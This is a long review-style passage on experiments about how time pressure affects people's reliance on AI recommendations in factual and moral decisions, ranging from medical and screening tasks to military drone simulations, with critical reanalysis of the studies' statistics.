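People might learn p from experience, but only if they can see whether the AI was right. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which people can work alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it at a cost, and update their beliefs from the outcomes. The dispatcher, however, will never know whether the patient who died would have lived if the ambulance had gone the other way, so she could accept many wrong recommendations without losing any confidence in the system.

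The model also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a correct recommendation. Suppose checking makes the reviewer reject 5% of correct recommendations, and each such rejection does 100 units of harm. Since 90% of recommendations are correct, this adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units of harm per recommendation. With k at 0.01, the net benefit of checking the easy case falls from 5.1 to 0.6 units, so the check is still worth making. In the hard case it falls from 0.4 to −4.1 units, so checking does more harm than good.

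Finally, the reviewer has to recognise an error when she sees it. If a dispatcher has never thought of ranking patients by survival as a moral choice, she won't see anything wrong with the ranking, however long she reads the call notes. Her τ is practically infinite, so under the formula she should accept the suggestion at once. She might see the problem if the man's family asked her why his remaining years hadn't counted, but she won't have that conversation before the ambulance reaches the junction.

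## Experiments on hurry and reliance on factual advice

When advice can be checked against a right answer, as with the two patients' chances of survival, researchers can compare how often people accept wrong advice when they have little time and when they have plenty. The results conflict, partly because hurried people can agree with a system more often by accepting more of its correct answers, without accepting more of its mistakes.

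### Prescribing medicine to aliens

The clearest evidence that hurry increases overreliance comes from the second of two experiments that Swaroop and colleagues published in 2024. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to work out which medicine treated the most symptoms. A second medicine was acceptable but treated fewer, and the others were wrong. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation from the start, while others saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change.

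Participants under time pressure saw a clock that allowed 60 seconds for each alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if the advice came later. The clock turned red at zero, but participants could keep working. In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without the clock. Those who saw the advice first accepted 56% of the flawed recommendations with the clock and 51% without it, but the difference was not significant. However, people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared, so the blocks without it were a poor comparison.

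In the second experiment, each of the 316 people worked either with clocks throughout or without them. The accuracy score gives half a point for the second-best medicine.

| When the advice came | Clock | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Flawed advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| Never | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
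| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is very unlikely to be due to chance. But about half of the flawed recommendations were for the second-best medicine, so doctors who overrelied on the AI did not necessarily give their aliens a wrong one. The AI was also more useful under time pressure, which lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points among people without advice but by only 3 among those who saw the advice first.

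### More agreement without clearly more accepted errors

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

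People changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds, compared with 14.8% of those they had seen for 10. But the published averages imply that their first answers were also wrong more often, about 37% of the time after 2 seconds and 32% after 10. Mistakes therefore rose by about 15% and changes of answer by about 20%, so most of the increase in changes may have come from people having more mistakes to correct, with little change in their willingness to defer.

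Hua and colleagues had predicted that hurried people would also accept more of the system's errors, but they found no significant difference. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44% at the 2-second limit, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10. The smaller drop at 10 seconds is in the predicted direction, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

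In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) studied how people used good and bad advice. They had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or made up, a task people do only slightly better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. Each judged 24 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. For eight reviews, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For another eight, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. For the remaining eight, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

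With the time limit, people were less likely to correct a wrong initial answer when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a right initial answer when the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant admitted to doing so. But greater reliance should also lead people to accept more of the AI's good advice, so the drop in both measures looks more like careless answering. In the researchers' regression analysis, the type of pressure didn't significantly predict either measure, though it did predict overall accuracy.

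The time limit seems to have worked mainly by making people anxious. They took about 30 seconds per review without it and 20 seconds with it, even though it allowed them to work at nearly their usual pace.

The threat of losing money, by contrast, slowed people down. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the errors were so hard to find.

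Higher stakes may not make people more sceptical of AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants deferred to wrong advice more when the stakes were higher, though this was only a trend. They rejected the AI's advice more often in slower decisions, whether it was right or wrong. But the researchers did not set the time for each decision, so disagreeing with the AI may have slowed people down, rather than slower decisions leading to more disagreement.

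### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Most of these participants were members of the public. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people with training in pathology. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour.

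Participants made estimates about 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, about the same images with an AI's estimates shown. Each time, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest. Overall, participants' estimates improved with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

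Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA sequencing requires. They treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. Of the 560 estimates that people made with the AI, 67 had crossed the threshold to the same side as the AI's estimate. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

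Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. This is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the person's first estimate was already wrong. When the AI was wrong and the person's first estimate was correct, people must therefore have switched to a wrong one more than 7% of the time. But nobody estimated the images twice without the AI, so some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway.

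Automation bias occurred in 19 cases under time pressure and 19 without it. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true figure instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that hurry made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But the evidence for greater severity is weak. The errors varied so much that, with 19 cases in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

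There is better evidence that hurry increased reliance in general. Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0, for ignoring the AI, to 1, for adopting its figure. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's 60% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. But the score counts any change from the first estimate as reliance. Someone who moved away from the AI, from 20% to 10%, would still score 0.17, so more erratic estimates could raise the average even if people deferred to the AI no more than before.

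In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data with a method that weights the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's figure separately. Pathologists again gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure, though in both conditions they gave slightly more weight to their own estimates than to the AI's. Giving the AI more weight when hurried may have been sensible, because their unaided estimates were less accurate then.

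### Which answer came first

Hurry can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people solve spatial and counting problems, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion, and varied the time allowed for each step separately. People given more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of the time allowed for the first step depended on the task.

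Rastogi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their participants used extra time to reject wrong advice. But they showed the AI's prediction at the start, whereas Cao and colleagues showed it after people had answered. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, suggests that hurry kept people close to whichever answer came first. On this account, a hurried dispatcher will tend to follow a recommendation that appears with the emergency calls, but to keep her own choice if she has already chosen a patient when it appears.

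Hua and colleagues' results appear to contradict this, because their participants answered before seeing the advice and still changed their answers more when hurried. But the time limit applied only to looking at the photographs, so it made the first answers worse while leaving participants unlimited time to change them. The pathologists also gave their own estimates first, but they did so two weeks before they saw the AI's figure beside the image. They had probably forgotten their estimates by then, so the advice effectively came first.

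Time pressure in the alien experiment applied to both steps. It raised acceptance of flawed advice by 18 percentage points when the advice came first and by 8 when people answered before seeing it. Judging from the published standard errors, chance would produce a difference this large between the two increases about one time in four, so the experiment doesn't establish that answering first protects people from the effects of hurry. Under time pressure, people who answered first were about as accurate as those who saw the advice first, but took 14 seconds longer per alien, which is most of the time the dispatcher has.

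*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two earlier luggage-screening experiments that did find an advantage in inspecting the image before seeing the aid's advice. Participants inspected X-ray images for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some of them with an aid of high or low reliability. The shorter time reduced performance with or without an aid when the advice came before the inspection. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time reduced performance only among people who had no aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

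Performance can fall because people accept wrong advice or because they reject correct advice, and researchers have drawn different lessons from this study. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as showing that people relied less on an aid when time was short. Both can be true, since people may accept many incorrect recommendations with or without time pressure but accept fewer when hurried.

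### How reliable the aid is

When an aid performs better than the person using it, following it more closely in a hurry improves decisions. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure reduced this under-reliance, so people followed the aid and did at least as well as it would have.

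*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no such benefit from a weaker aid. The researchers gave 45 people either 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray image for a gun or a knife. For half the images, participants first saw the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time. Participants were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it. Those with 5 seconds were less accurate than those with 10 (83.7% against 90.4%), but they didn't rely more on the aid.

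Rieger and colleagues suggest that people in earlier experiments had much less time, so they may have had no choice but to follow the aid. The task in their own experiment was also fairly easy and the aid only moderately reliable, so it was reasonable not to rely on it. People in a hurry may therefore rely more on an aid only if they have reason to think it will do better than they can.

This experiment also measured checking directly. Participants could see only a small part of each image and had to move a window across it with the mouse, so the software recorded how much they uncovered. When the luggage contained no weapon, people stopped searching sooner if they had an aid, and also if they had less time. But hurry did not reduce searching significantly more with the aid than without it, though with 45 people the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

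### How hard the advice is to check

The experiments also differ in how well participants could check the advice. In the alien puzzles, everything needed to test a recommendation stayed on the screen. In the face experiment, the photographs were gone by the time the advice appeared, so participants could only weigh their memory of the faces against the system's record, and more time at that stage would not have let them look again.

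Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether a more informative display protects people in a hurry. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants also detected fewer of the system's errors under the shorter limit.

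People used the advice more accurately when the system gave them more insight into its recommendations, but this transparency did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. People need time to read the extra information, so a display that makes errors easier to find may not help much when they have only 12 seconds. Information they can check at a glance, like the highlighted routes in the maze experiments, might help more.

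### Language models as advisers

Most of the systems in these experiments gave one short answer to one question. Language models can also plan a task, do parts of it and explain the result, so counting accepted recommendations misses much of what people hand over to them.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, studied 40 freelance software developers who had either one or four hours to build a small web application. They could use any AI tools, and most chose Claude or ChatGPT. The researchers recorded the developers' screens and keystrokes, then had a language model estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that the developer saved. A developer who took 150 steps to do work that would have taken 200 without AI would score 0.25.

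Developers with one hour averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those with four. They used the AI's output almost unchanged in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for the others, and rejected it in 15.6%, compared with 22.8%. So developers with less time handed over more work and questioned less of the output. The researchers didn't count accepted errors, so we don't know whether these developers also accepted more of them. Handing over more work may be reasonable when someone has only an hour for a long job.

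The study's evidence about hurry is also weaker than it looks, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used that assumption to test whether their score could detect the increase. Their other measures did not differ significantly between the groups, although the share of AI-written code was higher with one hour (15.2%) than with four (5.2%).

Padmakumar and colleagues also asked the developers questions about their own code. Those who had offloaded more understood it slightly less well, but the correlation (−0.145) was too weak to distinguish from zero among 40 people. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out a group who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code, but removing people who don't fit a pattern will always make it look stronger. Some people in that group had used the AI to learn how to build features they couldn't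 have built alone, which suggests that heavy reliance doesn't always reduce understanding.

In Haduong and Smith's hotel experiment, one group read explanations that ChatGPT had written to justify the AI's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Without extra pressure, this group was better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, but the time limit cancelled this benefit.

### Who overrelies

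People differed widely in ways the average effects do not show. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted flawed advice. In the second experiment, people who accepted it more often than others in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, with or without clocks. The design may explain some of this consistency, because the analysis seems to have pooled people who saw the advice first with people who saw it later. Even if the tendency belongs to the person, 20 minutes is too short to show that it is a lasting trait.

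The researchers also looked for personality traits that might predict overreliance, such as neuroticism or enjoyment of thinking, but found no significant predictors. However, the published figures are hard to interpret. The paper describes a correlation of −0.31 among 138 people as not significant and one of −0.04 as highly significant, when it should be the other way round.

The timing of advice may matter more for some people than for others. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who often overrelied on the advice got 55% right when it came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way, but took longer when they had to answer first. Swaroop and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test.

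Experience and confidence were better predictors of reliance among the pathologists. Those with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but that confidence may have come from seeing the AI agree with them. Haduong and Smith found that trust in the particular AI adviser predicted how people used its advice, but general trust in AI and aversion to risk did not.

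People can rely less on a system without being better at telling when it is wrong. In the face experiment, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's verdict on 33% of the pairs it got wrong and 30% of those it got right. For people who had been definite, both figures were about 7%. Confident people avoided more of the system's mistakes but also missed more of its corrections.

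## Experiments in which the recommendation concerns a moral choice

Researchers can say exactly when advice about the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample is wrong, because that share doesn't depend on what the pathologist thinks. Advice about bombing a building with civilians nearby is harder to judge, because it can get every figure right and still recommend something nobody ought to do. Experiments from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, in which cadets and officers played drone operators, come closest to combining such advice with a short deadline.

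### Drone operators with 4 or 15 seconds

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) first tested the task without varying the time. They showed 31 cadets radar grids with 100 grey cells, each representing ten allied soldiers. Two-thirds of the grids also had one white cell, an enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill any nearby allies. Cadets worked without help, with processed information about the enemy and the risk to allies, or with a recommendation.

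A later version, which Salatino and colleagues presented in 2025, added civilians and buildings. In it, 36 cadets and officers each faced 180 decisions about whether to attack. In a third of the scenarios, an attack was clearly justified. In another third, it was clearly wrong, because there were no enemies or because the risk to civilians and infrastructure outweighed the military gain. The rest were moral conflicts, in which attacking could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops.

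Participants had 15 seconds per decision in half the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half. They worked both with and without an AI, which gave its recommendation after they had looked at the details of the scenario. After each decision, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios that clearly called for an attack, 1.8% of those that clearly didn't, and 60.25% of the moral scenarios. Scenario type is the only factor that Salatino and colleagues report as affecting attacks. They mention no effect of the time limit or the AI.

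This reveals little about reliance, because Salatino and colleagues report how often participants attacked, not how often they followed the AI's recommendation. They had predicted that hurried participants would rely more on the AI. Suppose participants attack in 60% of the moral scenarios without advice, but with advice they attack in 80% of those where the AI recommends attacking and 40% of those where it recommends against it. If the AI recommends each option equally often, the overall rate is still 60%, although the advice has changed one decision in five.

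Judging by the published statistics, the analysis also seems to cover only about 28 of the 36 participants, and Salatino and colleagues don't explain why. When someone failed to decide in time, the software went straight on to the next scenario. If the missing participants are those who often ran out of time, the analysis left out the people whom time pressure affected most.

The average rating of responsibility did fall, from 75.22 without the AI to 69.11 with it, and from 73.26 with a 15-second limit to 70.82 with a 4-second limit. Both falls were statistically significant, but they amount to about 3% and 1% of the 200-point scale. In the moral scenarios, the shorter limit lowered the average by 3.5 points, from 73.82 to 70.28. Judging from the overall averages, it lowered ratings by about 1.9 points in the other scenarios. Salatino and colleagues take the difference as a sign that moral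 dilemmas are especially sensitive to time pressure.

They also take the ratings as evidence that hurry leads to overreliance, but the data don't establish this. Someone who had only 4 seconds to decide whether to bomb a position may be right to feel a little less responsible for the result, so the rating doesn't show that they thought less carefully or relied on the AI.

### Advice that was plainly wrong

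The follow-up preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, deals with reliance directly. Cadets and officers again decided whether to bomb a position, with or without an AI and under high or low time pressure, but some of the AI's recommendations were now obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. Time pressure did not increase this effect or significantly change moral decisions by itself. Participants again felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure, though they seemed to adjust this feeling when its advice was wrong.

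The researchers had expected time pressure to matter, but they conclude that moral decision-making is "more robust to cognitive constraints than previously thought". Knowing how they chose the scenarios helps in judging this conclusion.

The researchers started with 128 situations that differed in the importance of the target, the risk to civilians, civilian infrastructure and allied troops, and the consequences of attacking or holding back. Five officers rated 15 of these as clear cases for attacking, 15 as clear cases for holding back and 55 as morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 situations in which at least one of them would have. The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* reports that the officers chose to attack only 20% of the time. The researchers see this as hesitation and as proof that the scenarios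 were difficult.

That figure doesn't show whether individual officers found the choices hard. If it refers to the 15 chosen scenarios, it is the lowest figure possible, because at least one officer in five would have attacked in each. Practically every scenario then had a comfortable majority of four to one against attacking. If it refers to all 55 scenarios, the officers made 55 decisions to attack. If nobody would have attacked outside the 15 chosen scenarios, an average of 3.7 officers out of five favoured attacking in each of those 15. The opinion of the first five officers, who called the scenarios morally demanding, is better evidence of difficulty.

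It is also unclear how much moral judgement participants needed to spot the errors. A recommendation can be obviously wrong only if the right answer is obvious, as when an AI recommends bombing a place with no enemies. The ranking on the dispatcher's screen is closer to the advice of an AI that gives slightly too little weight to civilian lives, which would not be obviously wrong.

### Whether moral judgement is robust to hurry

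The conclusion about robustness has some support from studies of moral dilemmas without a machine, in which time pressure made hardly any difference on average. But several other explanations fit the Belgian results about as well.

One possibility is that the errors were too easy to find. In the checking model, a reviewer who checks for t seconds misses an error with probability e^(−t/τ). The table applies this formula to time limits of 4 and 15 seconds, assuming that the follow-up kept those limits and that participants spent all their time checking.

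| Difficulty of finding the error (τ) | Missed after 4 seconds | Missed after 15 seconds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 10 seconds | 67% | 22% | 45 points |
| 60 seconds | 94% | 78% | 16 points |
| 240 seconds | 98% | 94% | 4 points |

The extra 11 seconds help a lot with errors that are moderately hard to spot. They help little with obvious errors, which people find in 4 seconds anyway, or with very subtle ones, which most people still miss after 15. Participants followed some of the wrong advice, so either the errors weren't obvious to everyone, or participants noticed them and deferred anyway, in which case more time to check would not have helped.

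Fifteen seconds is also a strange choice for the unhurried condition. Tinghög and colleagues gave their hurried participants 35 seconds for a trolley problem, and Suter and Hertwig made their unhurried students wait three minutes. By those standards, everyone in Salatino and colleagues' experiment was in a hurry. Comparing 4 seconds with 15 can't show what someone would have decided after a quarter of an hour or a talk with a colleague.

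Repetition may also have protected participants from the effects of time pressure. Over 180 decisions, a cadet can work out a policy, such as attacking whenever the risk to civilians is below a third, and then apply it in a second or two. Because everyone worked under both time limits, participants could develop a policy in the slow blocks and use it in the fast ones. The experiment may therefore show that time pressure doesn't disturb a moral policy people already have. That would be more reassuring about a dispatcher who has handled hundreds of similar calls than about one who has never had to choose between two dying patients.

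The timing of the advice could also have hidden an effect. Participants saw the details of the scenario before the AI's recommendation, so many had probably formed a view already. Some experiments on factual advice suggest that time pressure keeps people close to their first answer once they have formed one.

The samples are also small. If each moral decision in the 2025 experiment counts as an independent draw, 28 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points in the attack rate between the two time limits. But the hypothesis is that time pressure changes the AI's effect, and that change would have to be about 13 points to have the same chance of being detected. A follow-up of similar size would have missed most smaller effects.

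In these experiments, a bad decision led only to an unpleasant picture. People were more willing to hand a choice between two donations to an AI when the donations were real, so operators might also be more willing to accept advice when the victims are real. Results from cadets may also not apply to dispatchers and benefit officials. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found cadets at the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the public.

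Moral choices do suffer when the time limit is even shorter. In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people watched videos of a simulated automated car and could make it change lanes. A group of five pedestrians appeared in one of the lanes, sometimes with a single pedestrian in the other. Participants generally avoided the group, but they were more likely to steer into it when they had one second before impact than when they had two or three. One second was probably too short to see who was where and press the right key. It's unlikely that participants cared less about how many people the car would hit.

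The Belgian experiments give fairly good, though not robust, evidence that practised soldiers can make this kind of decision about as well in 4 seconds as in 15, at least in a simulation.

### Aggressive and conservative advice

When the same researchers left the time limit out of the comparison, they showed more clearly that a machine can shift moral choices. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators in three blocks, one without an AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally challenging scenarios. Because the two AIs pushed decisions in opposite directions, the researchers could detect this influence without judging which decisions were right.

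Cadets said they felt less responsible when working with either AI than without one. The researchers also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own action. The usual method, which the group used in its first drone experiment, is to have people estimate the time between their action and its result, which seems shorter when they act deliberately. On the indirect measure, the sense of agency was stronger in morally challenging scenarios. This result compares types of scenario, while the ratings compare working with and without an AI, so the two don't conflict.

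### Three months with an adviser

Real operators know their systems better than these cadets did. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen et al., 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months in a military strategy course. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21, and helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

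At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. They chose from five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers and no civilians would die (about 6 million deaths) to one in which all the civilians and no soldiers would die (about 4 million). After each cadet's first choice, their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and the cadet chose again. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet chose a third time.

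The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 of the 62 cadets (48.39%). The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, changing the choices of 20 of 41 cadets and 10 of 21, respectively. Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice, 28 (93.33%) changed it again after receiving the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original choice.

The figures for robot and human advisers are nearly identical, but the groups were so small that the data are compatible with either adviser having been ahead by about 25 percentage points. The three months of teamwork may also have meant little to some participants. One cadet with a human adviser wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the project's name for the assistant.

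Being asked the same question three times may also have prompted some of the changes. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so they can't say how many changes were due to repetition. All the cadets also got the two recommendations in the same order. The second was closer to what most of them had chosen at the start, and to what armies teach about protecting civilians. This could explain why 19 cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at first and only one ended up less so. The second recommendation may have been more persuasive because of its content or because it came last.

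In their explanations, never more than 8% of the cadets said they were just following the adviser. Many gave reasons that matched the latest advice. Cadets often mentioned minimising deaths after the first recommendation, and they mentioned protecting civilians more often after the second. Several cadets with the robot said they didn't trust a computer's morals. Tossell and colleagues infer that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations, rather than producing blind obedience. That is plausible, but people who have just changed their minds don't always explain the change accurately.

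The cadets were not under time pressure, but the result matters for hurried decisions because many of the changes in their choices were temporary. A cadet could return to the original choice after hearing the other side, which the dispatcher can't do once the ambulance has passed the junction.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Not every experiment found that people follow the AI. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 Australian trainee officers played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless camera or phone. The gunner was to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of "vision AI",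 software that names the objects in a picture.

The first 54 participants saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference. Participants decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that participants could see too well to need help, so they blurred and darkened the clips for another 27. The labels still made no significant difference. This group did best with the wrong labels (72.2%), presumably by chance. With only 27 people, an effect of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

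In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues use the same experiments to question whether soldiers will pay attention to these systems. Both optimists, who expect the systems to improve soldiers' moral decisions, and pessimists, who expect them to do damage, assume that soldiers will. The participants seem to have relied on what they saw themselves instead.

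Participants may have trusted the labels too much. Using a statistical model, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate that participants who watched clear footage with a wrong label decided correctly 94% of the time when a stranger in uniform held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the stranger held a camera. That means they shot about two-thirds of these camera holders, which the researchers attribute to the camera's unusual shape. Yet the researchers also describe participants as hesitant to shoot, because 96.1% of decisions were correct for holding fire and 68.9% for shooting. These percentages fit the other results only if they are the shares of participants' decisions to hold fire, and of their decisions to shoot, that were correct. In that case, decisions to hold fire were nearly always right and almost a third of decisions to shoot were wrong, which suggests that participants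 shot too readily.

Participants may have had a good reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong as often as they were right and so were no more accurate than chance. Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The researchers suggest that future experiments use an AI that is right 80% of the time, which would be a fairer test of whether soldiers defer to a reliable system.

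The labels also named objects without recommending an action, and the rules for opening fire had already settled the moral question, so participants only had to judge whether the stranger was a threat. Some found the clips drawn out and felt no urgency, which the researchers think may have made them rely less on the labels. The researchers call for experiments with less time and more ethical ambiguity.

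### Whether the machine's reasons matter

A hurried person may have time to read a recommendation but not the reasons for it. A deadline should therefore weaken the influence of moral advice if people are persuaded mainly by the reasons, but not if the recommendation alone is enough to persuade them. In the second case, the advice would still influence people, but they would lose the chance to examine it.

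Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used the footbridge dilemma to test how advice affects moral judgement. Before judging whether it was right to push a stranger off the bridge, participants read advice for or against it, with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants judged that pushing was right.

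| Adviser | Advised to push, with an argument | Advised to push, no argument | Advised not to push, with an argument | Advised not to push, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, which was no larger when the advice included an argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas so unpleasant that they take any advice as an easy way out. In support, they point out that among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor, although the text was identical. They suspect that people followed the advice first and found justifications later.

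The effect may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Krügel and colleagues excluded everyone who couldn't say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this beforehand, but advice that people forget probably hasn't influenced them much. The experiment also had no group without advice. Since only 15% to 25% of people approved of pushing in the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, most of the influence probably came from the advice to push.

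Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, got a different result on the effect of giving reasons. Their participants answered 18 moral dilemmas aloud. For 12 of these, three groups first heard an answer that most people would reject. One group heard it from six people on a video call, who were actors in the experiment. The other two heard it from a recorded robotic voice presented as an AI, which gave one group only its answer and gave the other a sentence or two of moral reasoning as well. A fourth group answered without any influence.

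On the researchers' measure, the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the six humans did, and the AI without reasons influenced them less. The measure is hard to interpret, though, because Venerina and colleagues say they compared answers with "predicted" ones derived from the uninfluenced group, but treat closeness to those predictions as a sign of conformity, when one would expect the opposite. They also don't report how far the AI without reasons moved people from what they would have said alone, so it may have had no effect.

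A simpler and more convincing result comes from comparing participants' spoken answers with the ones they wrote down privately. Spoken answers differed from written ones 56.15% of the time in the human group, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the AI that didn't. People went along with the human group in public but kept their own opinion. Those who agreed with the AI apparently meant it, or at least had no reason to pretend.

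The two experiments may have produced different results about reasons because they used different kinds of advice. Thoughtful people defend both answers to the footbridge dilemma, so neither answer looks like a malfunction. Venerina and colleagues deliberately chose answers that seemed wrong. In interviews, participants who heard these answers without reasons often concluded that the AI needed more training, whereas those who heard reasons described it as rational and well informed. Reasons may therefore matter most when a recommendation looks odd. If so, a dispatcher without time to read the reasons would be more likely to dismiss an odd recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

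*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four studies in which AI and human advice had similar effects on moral decisions. People who had already decided often changed their answers after receiving opposite advice. Wolff concludes that people use advice as a shortcut to save effort. The similar effects of AI and human advice are weak evidence for this, since people who carefully weighed the content of the advice wouldn't care who gave it either. In the first study, advice to respect a rule against harming reliably changed choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. Krügel and colleagues and Tossell and colleagues both found large effects of utilitarian advice, so the direction in which AI advice can shift choices probably depends on the dilemma.

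Many people choosing an adviser seem to care more about shared reasons than a shared decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), 121 people read three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One adviser reached the decision that the participant's values favoured but didn't argue from those values, one argued from them but reached the opposite decision, and one argued from them and reached the favoured decision. Participants said they would consult the adviser with shared reasons and the opposite decision about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for each of the others. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" one.

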